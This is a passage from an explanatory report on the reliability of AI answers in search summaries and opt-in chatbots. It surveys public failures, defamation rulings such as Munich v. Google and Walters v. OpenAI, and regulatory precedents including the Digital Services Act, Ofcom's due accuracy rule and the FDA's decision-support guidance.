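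Verasight's survey offers some support for giving readers a choice. In it, 22% of people said they would turn AI summaries off for all searches, and another 28% would do so for some. Fewer would probably use a real switch, because people tend to keep default settings. The 28% may want something a single switch can't provide, such as summaries for recipes but not for symptoms.

### Why stated trust is weak evidence of reliance

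The reliability threshold depends on how readily people rely on wrong answers compared with right ones, but a survey question about trust doesn't separate the two. Suppose half of the people who see AI Overviews believe all of them and the other half ignore them, while three quarters of chatbot users believe every answer and the rest ignore them. Trust is higher in chat, but in both places people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one, so the difference in trust doesn't change the threshold.

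People can also rely on an answer without trusting it much. Someone in a hurry may doubt AI in general but still accept its answer about a shop's opening hours because checking isn't worth the time. Many people give convenience as a reason for using AI, which suggests that this is common. In Xu, Dash and colleagues' experiment, placement significantly affected attitudes but not stated trust.

People who trust AI answers do not necessarily check them less. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they always or often click through, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. The institute suggests that people may use the links to learn more rather than to verify the answer, or that they come to trust the answers because the sources match. Another possibility is that people who distrust the summaries skip them, and so have no reason to open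 their links.

In a 2024 poll by KFF, an American health policy organization, 56% of adults were not confident that they could tell true from false information from AI chatbots. Even among people who used AI, half were not confident. If their doubts are justified, they rely on wrong answers almost as readily as on right ones. In the Michigan poll, only 20% of people over 50 doubted that they could spot misinformation in online health information in general. Either group could be mistaken about its ability, and finding out would require testing people on answers known to be right or wrong.

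## Public failures and court rulings

News reports, medical case reports and lawsuits sometimes document the harm caused by a wrong AI answer, which surveys and accuracy tests rarely do. These reports and lawsuits describe serious mistakes both in answers nobody requested and in chats that people chose to open. Court rulings so far don't differ consistently between the two.

### Rocks and glue

In mid-May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. Within two weeks, people were sharing screenshots of an overview that recommended eating at least one small rock a day and of another that suggested adding glue to pizza sauce so the cheese would stick.

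Google explained both mistakes in a blog post at the end of the month. Hardly anyone had written seriously about eating rocks, but a geological software company had republished a satirical article on the subject, and the system used it as a source. The glue suggestion repeated a joke from a discussion forum. Someone who opened the satirical article would probably have recognized the joke from its tone, but the overview repeated the claim without that tone. A chatbot that searches the web can make the same mistake.

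Anyone in the US who used Google could have seen these answers. But Google said practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, so most people probably saw the answer shared as a joke on social media and would not have believed it. Google also said many of the screenshots were fake, including ones about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars.

Google made more than a dozen changes. Its systems got better at detecting nonsensical questions that shouldn't produce an overview, and they relied less on satire and forum posts. Google also restricted overviews for searches where they hadn't proved helpful and added further restrictions for health searches. Many of these changes were a form of abstention, since they stopped overviews from appearing without making the model more accurate.

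Google added that it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in every 7 million unique searches with an overview. The policies cover harmful or obscene material, and an overview can get a date wrong without violating them, so this figure is not an error rate.

### False headlines on iPhones

Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for Apple devices, reached Britain in December 2024. One feature condensed several notifications from an app into a line or two. Within days, some users read in a summary of BBC News alerts that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. This was false, and the BBC had never reported it. The claim appeared under the BBC's name, and the broadcaster complained to Apple.

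A summary of New York Times alerts also said that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant. In January 2025 another summary said Luke Littler had won the world darts championship before he had played the final.

Only the newest and most expensive iPhones could run Apple Intelligence, and at first users had to turn it on. Nobody outside Apple knows how many users saw each false headline. These users had accepted AI features in general but had not asked for rewritten BBC news, so the case falls between default placement and a free choice.

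Apple first promised to make it clearer when a notification was a summary. In mid-January 2025 it suspended the summaries for all news and entertainment apps, beginning with a test version of its next software update. Apple restored them later that year in iOS 26, but asked users whether they wanted them and warned that summarizing could change a headline's meaning.

The threshold formula suggests that these summaries needed to be extremely reliable. Without them, readers would have seen a short, accurate headline written by a journalist, so a correct summary saved a few seconds, while a wrong one replaced a true statement with a false one. The same would be true of a summary a reader had requested, if it replaced an equally good headline.

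### Health advice in AI Overviews

On January 2, 2026, The Guardian reported errors in health answers from Google's AI Overviews. One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. The charity Pancreatic Cancer UK told the newspaper that this was the opposite of the right advice, and that patients who followed it might not take in enough calories to withstand chemotherapy or surgery. Another overview wrongly listed the Pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer.

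A third answer gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity. The British Liver Trust warned that someone with serious liver disease might therefore think their results were normal and skip a follow-up appointment.

Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, and that the overviews it could assess linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice. By January 11 it had stopped showing overviews for two of the searches about liver tests, but the Guardian found that slightly different wording still produced an overview. In February the newspaper reported that health overviews carried no warning when they first appeared. Readers saw one only if they clicked "Show more" and reached the end of the extra text.

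Anyone who typed a similar question could have seen this advice, but The Guardian did not identify a patient who was harmed by it. The charities' warnings about possible harm are credible because they know how patients use such information, but the warnings can't show how many people were misled.

### A poisoning after a chat

The best-documented injury comes from an opt-in chat. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. Over the next day he became more paranoid and began to hallucinate. He had no history of mental illness, but his blood contained about 1,700 milligrams of bromide per liter, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

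He told the doctors that he had wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online and used for three months. He spent three weeks in the hospital.

The doctors never saw the conversation, so they couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had recommended eating bromide or the man had misapplied an answer about something else, such as cleaning. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its reply included bromide. It noted that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. A chatbot can ask that question, which an AI Overview can't easily do, so ChatGPT had a chance to prevent the injury.

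Although the patient had chosen to use an AI and had studied nutrition in college, he didn't check the answer well enough. One case can't show how chat users usually behave, but it does show that someone who chooses to ask an AI may not be cautious about the answer, even over three months and when the question is about their own health.

### What these cases can't show

The poisoning does not show that chat is more dangerous than search, because failures in search and chat become public in different ways. A journalist can test dozens of searches in an afternoon and publish screenshots that others can check, whereas mistakes in private chats often stay hidden. Suppose search and chat each mislead 1,000 people, and outsiders discover 5% of the search cases and 0.5% of the chat cases. The public record would then contain 50 failures from search and 5 from chat.

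Cases are more useful for showing how harm happens than for estimating how often. An AI system can present a joke without its context, merge separate news alerts, give figures without the patient details they depend on, or name a chemical substitute without asking what the substitute is for. Only the merging of alerts is specific to one display surface.

These cases also show how quickly companies can act. Google restricted AI Overviews within weeks in 2024 and removed two liver searches within nine days in 2026. Apple suspended its news summaries about a month after the BBC's complaint. Withholding an answer is evidently much faster than making a model reliable. But the reworded liver searches suggest that a quick response can cover little more than the examples the newspaper reported.

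### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

In May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ruled that AI Overviews are Google's own statements. The case began when someone searched for a Munich publishing company along with *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), a word Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview opened with "Yes", described the company as known for dubious business practices, listed the features of the alleged scam, and gave customers advice on what to do about it.

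The system had confused the publisher and a related company with unrelated businesses. Its first source was a law firm's article that didn't mention either company. The companies' lawyers emailed Google on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so they resubmitted the complaint through its online form. On February 10, a search still produced a similar overview. Google asked for more information on February 24. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business.

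Under German case law, a search engine that only helps people find other websites normally only has to act after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. Google relied on this protection. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had explained in 2018 that people can't make practical use of the internet without search engines, which would be nearly impossible to run if they had to check every page in advance. The court also reasoned that a search company usually has no contact with the people who wrote those pages, so it can't find out whether their claims are true.

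LG München I found that neither reason covered AI Overviews. The links already make the internet usable, so a summary above them may be convenient but isn't essential. Google can also check a summary against its sources without contacting anyone, but it failed to do so even after the publishers complained.

The court gave most weight to the overview's having made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. It also noted that the system used its own wording and structure, and that only Google could influence the algorithms. If Google weren't responsible, the publishers might have had no remedy, because they couldn't sue other websites for an accusation those websites never made. For the same reasons, the court refused Google the protection that EU law gives companies that merely host other people's content. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood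 ordinary but the theory of liability new.

### Links and warnings in Munich

Google argued that reasonable users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but held that the chance to disprove a statement doesn't normally excuse whoever made it. German courts take the same view of newspaper headlines. If a headline makes a complete accusation, a correction on an inside page doesn't protect the newspaper, because many people read only the front page.

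The judges thought AI Overviews worked in much the same way. In their view, the text made sense by itself and gave no hint it might be unreliable, so readers had little reason to check it. They added that if readers had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it. The judges relied on legal precedent, not behavioral data, but field studies also suggest that people seldom open the pages an overview cites.

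This leaves some doubt about what a prominent warning would achieve. In a future case, Google could argue that it had placed a line above the answer telling readers to check it. However, a general notice that AI makes mistakes doesn't identify which sentence is wrong, and the comparison with headlines suggests that such a notice wouldn't have changed the outcome here.

### What the Munich court left open

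The judgment doesn't set a reliability threshold. The publishers wanted an order to stop Google from repeating particular claims, and under German law they could get one without proving that Google had been careless. Google could have lost the case even if its system were right 99.99% of the time. It now faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but the court did not award the publishers damages.

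The court also suggested that a company's duty to check an overview might begin only when somebody complains, but it didn't have to decide this because the publishers had complained. The question matters a good deal for Google, because checking every overview before displaying it would require far more work than investigating complaints, even complaints about violations that aren't obvious.

The court ruled only partly for the publishers. Google had to prove most of its factual accusations because they were damaging, and negative customer reviews weren't enough proof. But the court didn't consider the claim that the publishers worked with a debt collector damaging enough to require this of Google, so the publishers had to prove it false, and they hadn't.

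The ruling came in proceedings for quick, provisional relief. It was not final when Connor (2026) reported in June, in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, that Google would appeal, but the order took effect in the meantime. Google told The Decoder that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). The court, however, found that this overview had connected the publishers to businesses that no source had linked them with.

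An earlier case had suggested that German courts might rule this way. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* describes a September 2025 decision in which a Frankfurt court accepted that a false overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the case because the overview in question was not false.

### A different view from Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, took a different view of how people read AI answers. It rejected a perfume company's request to stop Google from naming the company's brands when users asked for "scent twins", meaning cheap imitations. The court found that a reasonably attentive user recognizes the AI text as a new format for search results and doesn't take it for Google's own content, even without a disclaimer.

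The perfume company had argued that the prominent position made the text look like Google's own. The judges concluded instead that putting an overview before the search results helps readers see that it summarizes those results. They treated AI Overviews and AI Mode alike, although users normally have to choose AI Mode.

SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's commentary, argues that the rulings don't necessarily conflict. The Berlin answers largely kept to their sources, while the Munich overview invented a connection. The legal questions also differed, because the Berlin court was deciding whether Google had used the trademarks in its own commercial communication. This is a fair explanation of the different outcomes, but it doesn't fully reconcile the courts' differing views of the typical reader. Neither judgment cites a survey or an experiment, though researchers could test how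 readers understand a summary.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In the leading American decision, the court ruled for OpenAI in a case about its chatbot, ChatGPT. Fred Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT falsely replied that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, which generally means making a false and damaging claim about someone to another person.

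In May 2025 a Georgia court dismissed the radio host's defamation case against OpenAI. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes Judge Tracie Cason's finding that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl about inaccurate information. The warnings were only part of the reason for the ruling, and Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* sets out three separate grounds.

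First, the court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. It considered both the warnings and what Riehl knew. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, knew that this version's training data ended before the lawsuit began, and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

Second, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was sufficiently at fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make things up. The court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however hard it had tried to prevent it. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done, and he had none. As a public figure, he also faced a stricter test called "actual malice", which requires proof that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. OpenAI's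 expert described its efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading, and Walters offered no evidence to the contrary.

Third, Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage. He also hadn't asked OpenAI for a retraction, which ruled out punitive damages.

Goldman, a law professor who thought the lawsuit was terrible, cautions that such a weak case can tell us little about stronger ones. He notes that if disclaimers alone were enough, such lawsuits would be pointless. He also worries about judging care by industry practice, because a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the standard it has to meet. For reliability, the second ground is probably the most important because it makes the company's precautions matter, whereas the Munich order did not depend on whether Google had been careful.

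### American and Canadian suits over AI Overviews

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a much stronger claim on its face. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, the company noticed in late 2024 that customers were canceling contracts. Former customers said they had read on Google that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but the state had never sued the company.

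The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that company executives found the false claims in AI answers at the top of Google's search results. When they typed the company's name, the search box also suggested phrases about a legal settlement. They tried and failed to correct the mistakes with Google's tools, and filed a defamation suit in March 2025.

If Wolf River can prove that readers believed the claim and that it lost business, it will avoid two of the problems that defeated Walters. Its failed attempts to get a correction could also help it show that Google was at fault, although the court would still have to decide what a reasonable company would have done. The suit began in a Minnesota state court and had reached federal court by July 2025, according to Today's General Counsel's *Lawsuit Tests Defamation Law's Application to AI Hallucinations* (2025). It was still unresolved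 when The Star covered it that November.

The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google in Canada after an AI Overview falsely identified him as a sex offender. The OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026) records that a concert was cancelled because of the mistake. Search Engine Journal reports that the false summary no longer appears and that Google's help pages warn that AI responses may include mistakes.

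A concert organizer who reads an overview may never have seen that help page, so the page is weaker evidence of a warning than the notices Riehl saw in ChatGPT. MacIsaac may also have an easier case than Walters because Canadian law generally presumes that a defamatory statement is false and doesn't require ordinary plaintiffs to prove negligence. As of the reports in May 2026, the suit was new and no court had ruled on these points.

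### Placement, national law or the facts

Google lost a case in Munich over an answer it displayed by default, and OpenAI won one in Georgia over an answer in a chat. Other cases make it doubtful that these rulings support a higher standard for default answers.

In September 2025 a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot, Grok, from repeating a false claim that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. Grok had made the claim publicly on the social network X, in reply to a user's request. In the US, the activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google, saying its former chatbot, Bard, falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July a Delaware judge denied Google's request to dismiss the case, leaving the new questions about AI for later.

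A Canadian case shows that a company can be liable for its chatbot's wrong answer even if the answer links to the correct information. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted fares after a death in his family. The chatbot wrongly said that he could claim the discount after traveling, though it also linked to a page with the correct policy. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

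| Case | Surface | What the plaintiff wanted | Important facts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich publishers v. Google | AI Overview | An order to stop | Claims in no source; similar text after a complaint | Google lost; not final as of June 2026 |
| Perfume company v. Google (Berlin) | AI Overviews and AI Mode | An order to stop | A trademark dispute; answers largely matched their sources | Google won |
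| Campact v. xAI (Hamburg) | Grok's public replies | An order to stop | A false claim about funding | xAI lost, in a provisional ruling |
| Walters v. OpenAI (Georgia) | ChatGPT | Damages | The only known reader didn't believe it; no loss | OpenAI won |
| Starbuck v. Google (Delaware) | Bard | Damages | Still in dispute | The case may proceed |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada (British Columbia) | Airline's chatbot | Compensation | The customer relied on it and lost money | The airline lost |

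Companies have won and lost cases over each kind of surface. The Munich and Georgia rulings differ partly because of national law. A German court can prohibit a false statement without finding fault, while Walters wanted damages and had to prove fault. The facts probably matter just as much. Had the Munich publishers sued in Georgia, they could have cited Google's slow response to their complaint as evidence of fault. Riehl's disbelief might have mattered less in Munich, where the court asks how an ordinary reader would understand the statement.

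Six cases on different legal questions can't prove that placement is irrelevant. In American courts, placement could affect the outcome because readers may know less about an AI answer in one place than in another. Someone who has used ChatGPT for months and seen its warnings is in a position like Riehl's, whereas some people don't realize that AI wrote the summary above their search results. A company might therefore find it easier to rely on a disclaimer in a chat than in a search summary.

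But a wrong answer can also hurt the people and companies it describes. Chat users may accept the risk of error for themselves, but they can't accept it for those they ask about. Wolf River and MacIsaac didn't choose to have an AI describe them, and they would have been no better off if their customers and concert organizers had read the same falsehoods in a chatbot.

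## Laws that vary duties with audience size, choice or presentation

Courts usually examine a wrong answer after it has hurt somebody, whereas legislators and regulators can set duties in advance. Some laws impose heavier duties on services with large audiences. Others vary duties according to whether people chose the content, how it is presented, or what people will use it for. Most of these laws require companies to manage risks or protect children. Only a few require accuracy, and those rarely depend on placement alone.

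### Audience size and the Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* reserves its heaviest duties for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. EU legislators reasoned that very large services can cause risks to society that differ "in scope and impact" from those of smaller ones. People count as users of a search engine if they search and see the results, even if they click on nothing, so they count whether or not they wanted an AI answer.

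The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on August 31, 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that the category previously contained only Google Search, with 364 million monthly users in the EU, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million. The designation puts ChatGPT, an opt-in chatbot, in the same legal tier as Google Search, which displays AI Overviews.

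The figure of 159.1 million counts only people who used ChatGPT's search function, averaged over the six months to March 2026. The average rose from 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025 (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026, *Between search and platform*) to 185.6 million a year later (OpenAI, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*).

The European Commission's legal reasoning was brief. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and that returns results in any format. Because ChatGPT can search the web to answer a question, the Commission called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies. Lorente and Gardhouse had made a similar argument in February, noting that the introduction to the EU's AI Act, a separate law, describes how a chatbot could serve as a search engine by combining search results into a single answer. The law firm Burges Salmon's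 commentary, *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, concludes that a service's function matters more than its owner's name for it.

The Commission could instead have designated ChatGPT a platform, as it did Reddit on the same day. But platforms distribute other people's content and get some legal protection for doing so. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the platform label would have implied that ChatGPT's answers are third-party material.

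### How much of ChatGPT the designation covers

Lawyers disagree about whether the new duties apply to everything ChatGPT does. Stan, relaying a report in Politico, writes that the Act should cover a request to name the candidates in a local election but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare it with Snapchat's designation, which covered its social network but not its private messages. But they see a case for treating the chat as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess alongside those of the search function. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU’s move* likewise considers the question open.

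On a narrow reading, the heavier duties would apply when ChatGPT searches the web for an answer about warfarin, but they might not when it answers the same question from memory in the same window. In Ibrahim and Zaki's test of doctor recommendations, answers from memory were much less accurate than answers based on a search. A narrow reading could therefore leave the less reliable answers with less supervision.

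### Supervision without an accuracy threshold

OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's notice. It must assess "systemic risks" every year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. These risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. OpenAI must then take reasonable and effective measures against the risks it finds, such as redesigning a feature or testing its algorithms. It must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The maximum fine is 6% of global annual turnover (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*).

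All these duties concern how a company manages risk. The Act sets no minimum accuracy for answers, so no error rate automatically violates it. In May 2026, about two years after designating the shopping site Temu, the Commission fined it €200 million for failing to assess the risks of illegal products properly, rather than for exceeding a set number of dangerous products.

Under the Act, companies must still consider how their services spread misleading content, even when it is legal. The most specific guidance on accuracy concerns elections. In guidelines from April 2024, the European Union recommends that very large services whose AI can generate misleading content set targets for the factual accuracy of their answers about elections and monitor the results. It also recommends that their AI systems rely on official sources where possible, quote them accurately and warn users about possible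 errors. The guidelines don't suggest a figure for the accuracy target. They apply to Google and, from January, to OpenAI because of the companies' size and the topic, regardless of whether a reader requested the answer.

The Act fits the threshold formula fairly well because it makes large services spend more on testing and prevention without requiring more certainty about each answer. Its focus on elections and public health also fits the main exception, which covers harms that grow faster than the audience. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the designated services would face "a higher standard of scrutiny and accountability", but she did not say their answers would have to be more accurate.

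The Act could also make an accuracy rule easier to enforce. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is using the Act's data access rules to study whether AI Overviews reduce visits to news sites. Researchers who can link their request to a systemic risk could try to use the same rules to get a representative sample of answers, which outside accuracy tests lack. They could then compare AI Overviews with ChatGPT's search answers, which nobody has yet done with data from both companies.

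### Television and video on demand

European television law once made a distinction much like the one between AI Overviews and chat. The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive of 2010 regulated on-demand video more lightly than broadcasts. The reasons given in its introduction were that people have more choice and control over what they watch on demand, and that on-demand services have a different impact on society.

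The rules differed most clearly in how they protected children. Broadcasters could not show programs that might seriously harm minors, such as pornography. An on-demand service could offer the same programs if it made sure minors would not normally see them. If a program was likely to cause minors less serious harm, broadcasters had to show it at a late hour or use a technical barrier, but the directive placed no such restriction on on-demand services.

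By 2018 many people, especially the young, were watching video on demand and on sharing sites such as YouTube. The EU revised the directive to give broadcasters and on-demand services the same basic rule that minors must not normally see harmful programs, with the strictest precautions for the worst material. The revision made the rules for on-demand video stricter but dropped the EU's outright ban on broadcasting the most harmful programs.

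This history offers some support for taking choice into account, but it also suggests that the distinction may not last. In 2018 viewers still chose each program, much as before, but on-demand video had become an ordinary way to watch television. A lighter rule for chat could face the same problem, since use of ChatGPT's search function has grown by more than half in the EU in a year.

The directive never required programs in general to be accurate. One remaining difference between its rules for television broadcasts and on-demand services is the right of reply, which it gives only to people whose reputation suffers because a television broadcast got its facts wrong. This is a stronger remedy for falsehoods in broadcasts, but it helps the person the false statement describes, who didn't choose the program whether it was broadcast or on demand, and it doesn't make the original statement more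 reliable.

### Radio broadcasts and requested phone calls

Two US Supreme Court decisions provide the best-known legal argument for treating unrequested content more strictly. One afternoon in October 1973, a New York radio station played "Filthy Words", a monologue by the comedian George Carlin. A man who heard it in his car with his young son complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting. The FCC decided it could have punished the station.

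In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), the court agreed by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that radio reaches people in the privacy of their homes and that even children too young to read can hear it. The station had warned listeners just before the monologue, but people tune in at different times, so many could miss a warning. Switching off the radio would not help, because they would already have heard the words.

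In *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), the Supreme Court considered a congressional ban on recorded sexual messages that people paid to hear by phone. The ban applied even to messages that were only indecent, a milder category than obscene. The justices unanimously struck down that part of the ban. They reasoned that a caller has to take deliberate steps to hear the message and is unlikely to be surprised by it. The government also hadn't shown that measures such as access codes and credit card payments would fail to keep children from listening.

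Parts of this reasoning apply well to AI answers. Access codes are like the controls that let parents and schools block Gemini, though these controls generally can't block AI Overviews. The radio warning that many listeners missed is like the hidden warning on Google's health overviews.

But a search is quite different from a radio broadcast, because the searcher has typed a question and expects some kind of answer. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court declined to extend *Pacifica* to the internet, partly because people seldom come across indecent material online by accident. An AI Overview falls between the two cases, since the reader asked for information but not for an AI's version of it. An unexpected notification is closer to the broadcast.

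The larger problem is that *Pacifica* and *Sable* are both about indecency. Someone who calls a sex line wants to hear something indecent, so the request removes most of the objection, but someone who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen and warfarin wants an accurate answer. A listener also knows at once that a broadcast is offensive, while a reader may never discover that an answer is wrong. The cases therefore support an off switch and better controls for children more than they support different levels of accuracy.

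The FCC adopted a rule against false broadcasts in 1992, after a series of radio hoaxes. A station breaks the rule if it broadcasts information about a crime or catastrophe that it knows is false, and the broadcast causes substantial public harm that the station could foresee. The rule applies only to broadcasters, so the duty depends on where the information appears, as well as on the stakes and the station's knowledge. An AI company would not break a similar rule by displaying a mistake it didn't know about, wherever the mistake appeared.

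A broader American accuracy rule would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and rejected the idea that false statements get no constitutional protection. Courts have not settled how far that protection extends to AI-written text, but Congress could not safely assume that *Pacifica* would justify a broader accuracy rule.

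### Due accuracy in British broadcasting

British broadcasting law is a better precedent because it requires accuracy directly. The Broadcasting Code of Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, requires television and radio news to be reported with "due accuracy". Broadcasters should normally correct significant mistakes quickly and on air. The BBC's Editorial Guidelines apply the same standard to all its output, not only news.

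The word "due" means the standard depends on the circumstances. The BBC considers the subject and nature of the content, the audience's likely expectations, and any signposting that affects them. A comedian on a panel show can exaggerate the price of a train ticket and still meet the standard, but a newsreader who gives the same figure probably can't. Under Ofcom's guidance, the requirement is higher for matters of particular public interest.

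Until recently, Britain also treated broadcasts differently from most services that viewers choose. Ofcom's due accuracy rule covered television and radio news and the BBC's on-demand services, but not on-demand services in general. Newspapers have no equivalent legal duty, although many belong to a self-regulatory body whose code requires them to take care not to publish inaccurate information. The British system is probably the strongest precedent for a placement-based accuracy rule, since it held broadcast news to a legal standard that an identical report elsewhere might not have had to meet.

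The distinction is weakening, however. The Media Act 2024 provides for a new Ofcom code for major on-demand services, including a requirement that their news be duly accurate. Ministers can consider audience size when deciding which services the code covers. As in the EU's revision of its television rules, British legislators decided that the viewer's choice no longer justified exempting the largest services.

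If "due accuracy" applied to AI answers, placement would matter only through its effect on what readers expect. People may expect more from Google's results page than from a chatbot that displays frequent warnings, although in the Reuters Institute's surveys, chatbot users reported at least as much trust in the answers as people who saw AI answers in search. The subject of the question would also matter. An answer about warfarin would need to be very accurate in either place, since readers expect a serious answer to a medical question wherever they ask it.

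Ofcom applies the standard to individual broadcasts after viewers complain or its own staff notice a problem, and it doesn't calculate error rates. A regulator could examine a few hundred disputed news reports this way, but a search engine constantly produces new answers and shows different versions to different users. A rule for AI answers would need some way to judge the system that produces them as well as the individual answers.

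Letting signposting lower the standard readers are entitled to expect also carries a risk, because a company could weaken its own duty by displaying a notice that "AI can make mistakes." Broadcasters usually use signposts to tell the audience what kind of program they are watching, such as satire or a personal opinion, not to warn that any sentence in the evening news might be wrong.

### One recommendation or a list of options

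US rules on medical software address how a recommendation is presented. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software, but a 2016 law exempted certain programs that help with clinical decisions, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out two of the conditions for the exemption. The software must support or provide recommendations to a health professional, and the professional must be able to review the basis for them without relying primarily on the software.

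In September 2022 the FDA interpreted these conditions to mean that a program offering a list of options could qualify for the exemption but one giving a single, specific answer could not. For example, the FDA would treat a program that told doctors which painkiller to give patients on warfarin as a medical device, but might exempt one that listed several suitable painkillers and the reasons for each.

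The FDA's reason was automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. It thought this was more likely when software gives one answer instead of several, or when a doctor has to decide quickly. Under the threshold formula, a similar increase in reliance on wrong answers would justify a higher threshold for AI Overviews, though the FDA's single-answer concern was about the number of options rather than whether anybody requested them.

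Critics complained that the rule made developers invent choices. According to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), a company had to add alternatives to keep its exemption even when medical guidelines clearly favored one treatment. The extra options could make the advice look more cautious but be less sound.

On January 6, 2026, the FDA relaxed its approach, saying it doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements against software that gives one recommendation when only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions for the exemption. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* notes that the FDA removed the 2022 wording about single answers and lists, though software that gives a "specific" treatment output still fails one of the conditions.

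Lawyers describe the change differently. Arnold & Porter calls it a major change in interpretation, while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) argues that the FDA kept its reading of the statute and only relaxed enforcement. Both point out that the FDA hasn't defined "clinically appropriate". The guidance is non-binding, according to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*.

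The FDA can regulate software that falls outside the exemption as a device, and depending on the risk, the maker may have to show evidence that it works before selling it. The rule determines who has to prove their product's performance, without setting a particular accuracy that the product must reach. This could be a useful model for AI answers, because the law could require companies to produce test results for answers displayed in some places without setting one percentage for every question.

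On the FDA's 2022 reasoning, a chatbot might deserve more scrutiny than an AI Overview, because a chatbot usually gives one answer with nothing beside it, whereas an AI Overview appears above a list of other pages. The list protects people only if they look at it, but the field studies give no reason to think that people would check a chatbot's answer more often, so the comparison doesn't favor a lower standard for chat.

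The exemption also depends on the reader. It covers software for professionals, who have the training to question a recommendation, but not software that gives the same recommendation to patients. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug is usually in the patient's position. If the reader's ability to check an answer is what matters, distinguishing between doctors and patients would make more sense than distinguishing between search and chat.

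### High-risk uses in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires accuracy only of systems it classifies as high-risk. These must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" for their purpose and perform consistently throughout their lifetime. The developer must state that level, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. The Act sets no general percentage, because an error rate acceptable for sorting job applications might be far too high for controlling a medical device.

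The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly based on what its developer intends it to be used for. The Act lists areas such as hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, and also covers AI in certain products that already need outside safety checks, including many medical devices. Software intended to calculate a patient's warfarin dose could qualify. Its classification wouldn't depend on whether a nurse asked for the dose or it appeared automatically on the patient's record.

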